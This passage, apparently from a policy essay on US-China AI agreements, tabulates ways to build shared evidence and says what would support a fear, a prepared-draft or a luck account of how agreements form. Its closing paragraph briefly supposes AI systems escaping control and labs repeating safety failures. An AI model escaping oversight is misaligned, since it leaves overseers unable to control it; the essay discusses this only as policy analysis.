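| Secret war game | Private conviction | Telling the rival, who would have to believe it |
| AI crisis game in one country | Private conviction | American and Chinese officials playing together |
| Demonstration | Either | Tests that both sides control, watched together |
| Joint inquiry | Common knowledge of a cause | Records and investigators that both trust |
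| Agreement drafted in advance | Common knowledge of what each would accept | Officials, not only experts, endorsing the text |

### What would favour each view

The fear view would gain support if an incident badly frightened leaders in both capitals and they soon accepted burdensome limits they had refused before, such as a verified cap on training. It would lose support if they accepted such limits without a frightening incident. Another channel or joint statement would be little evidence either way, because the fear view already allows for those.

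Researchers could test the window view by comparing the next agreement with drafts written before the event that prompted it. A close match would support the view, and so would an alarming incident that produced no agreement because nobody had a draft. If frightened governments quickly invented and adopted something new, fear would deserve more of the credit. Researchers should record the available proposals now, because after an agreement it is easy to find some earlier document that resembles it.

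The luck view would look stronger if companies relaxed their safeguards after a quiet year, if officials cited past escapes as proof that control worked, or if one laboratory repeated another's failure. It would look weaker if serious incidents became rarer while AI systems became more capable and outside investigators could check the figures. A rise in reported near misses could result from either better reporting or worse control.
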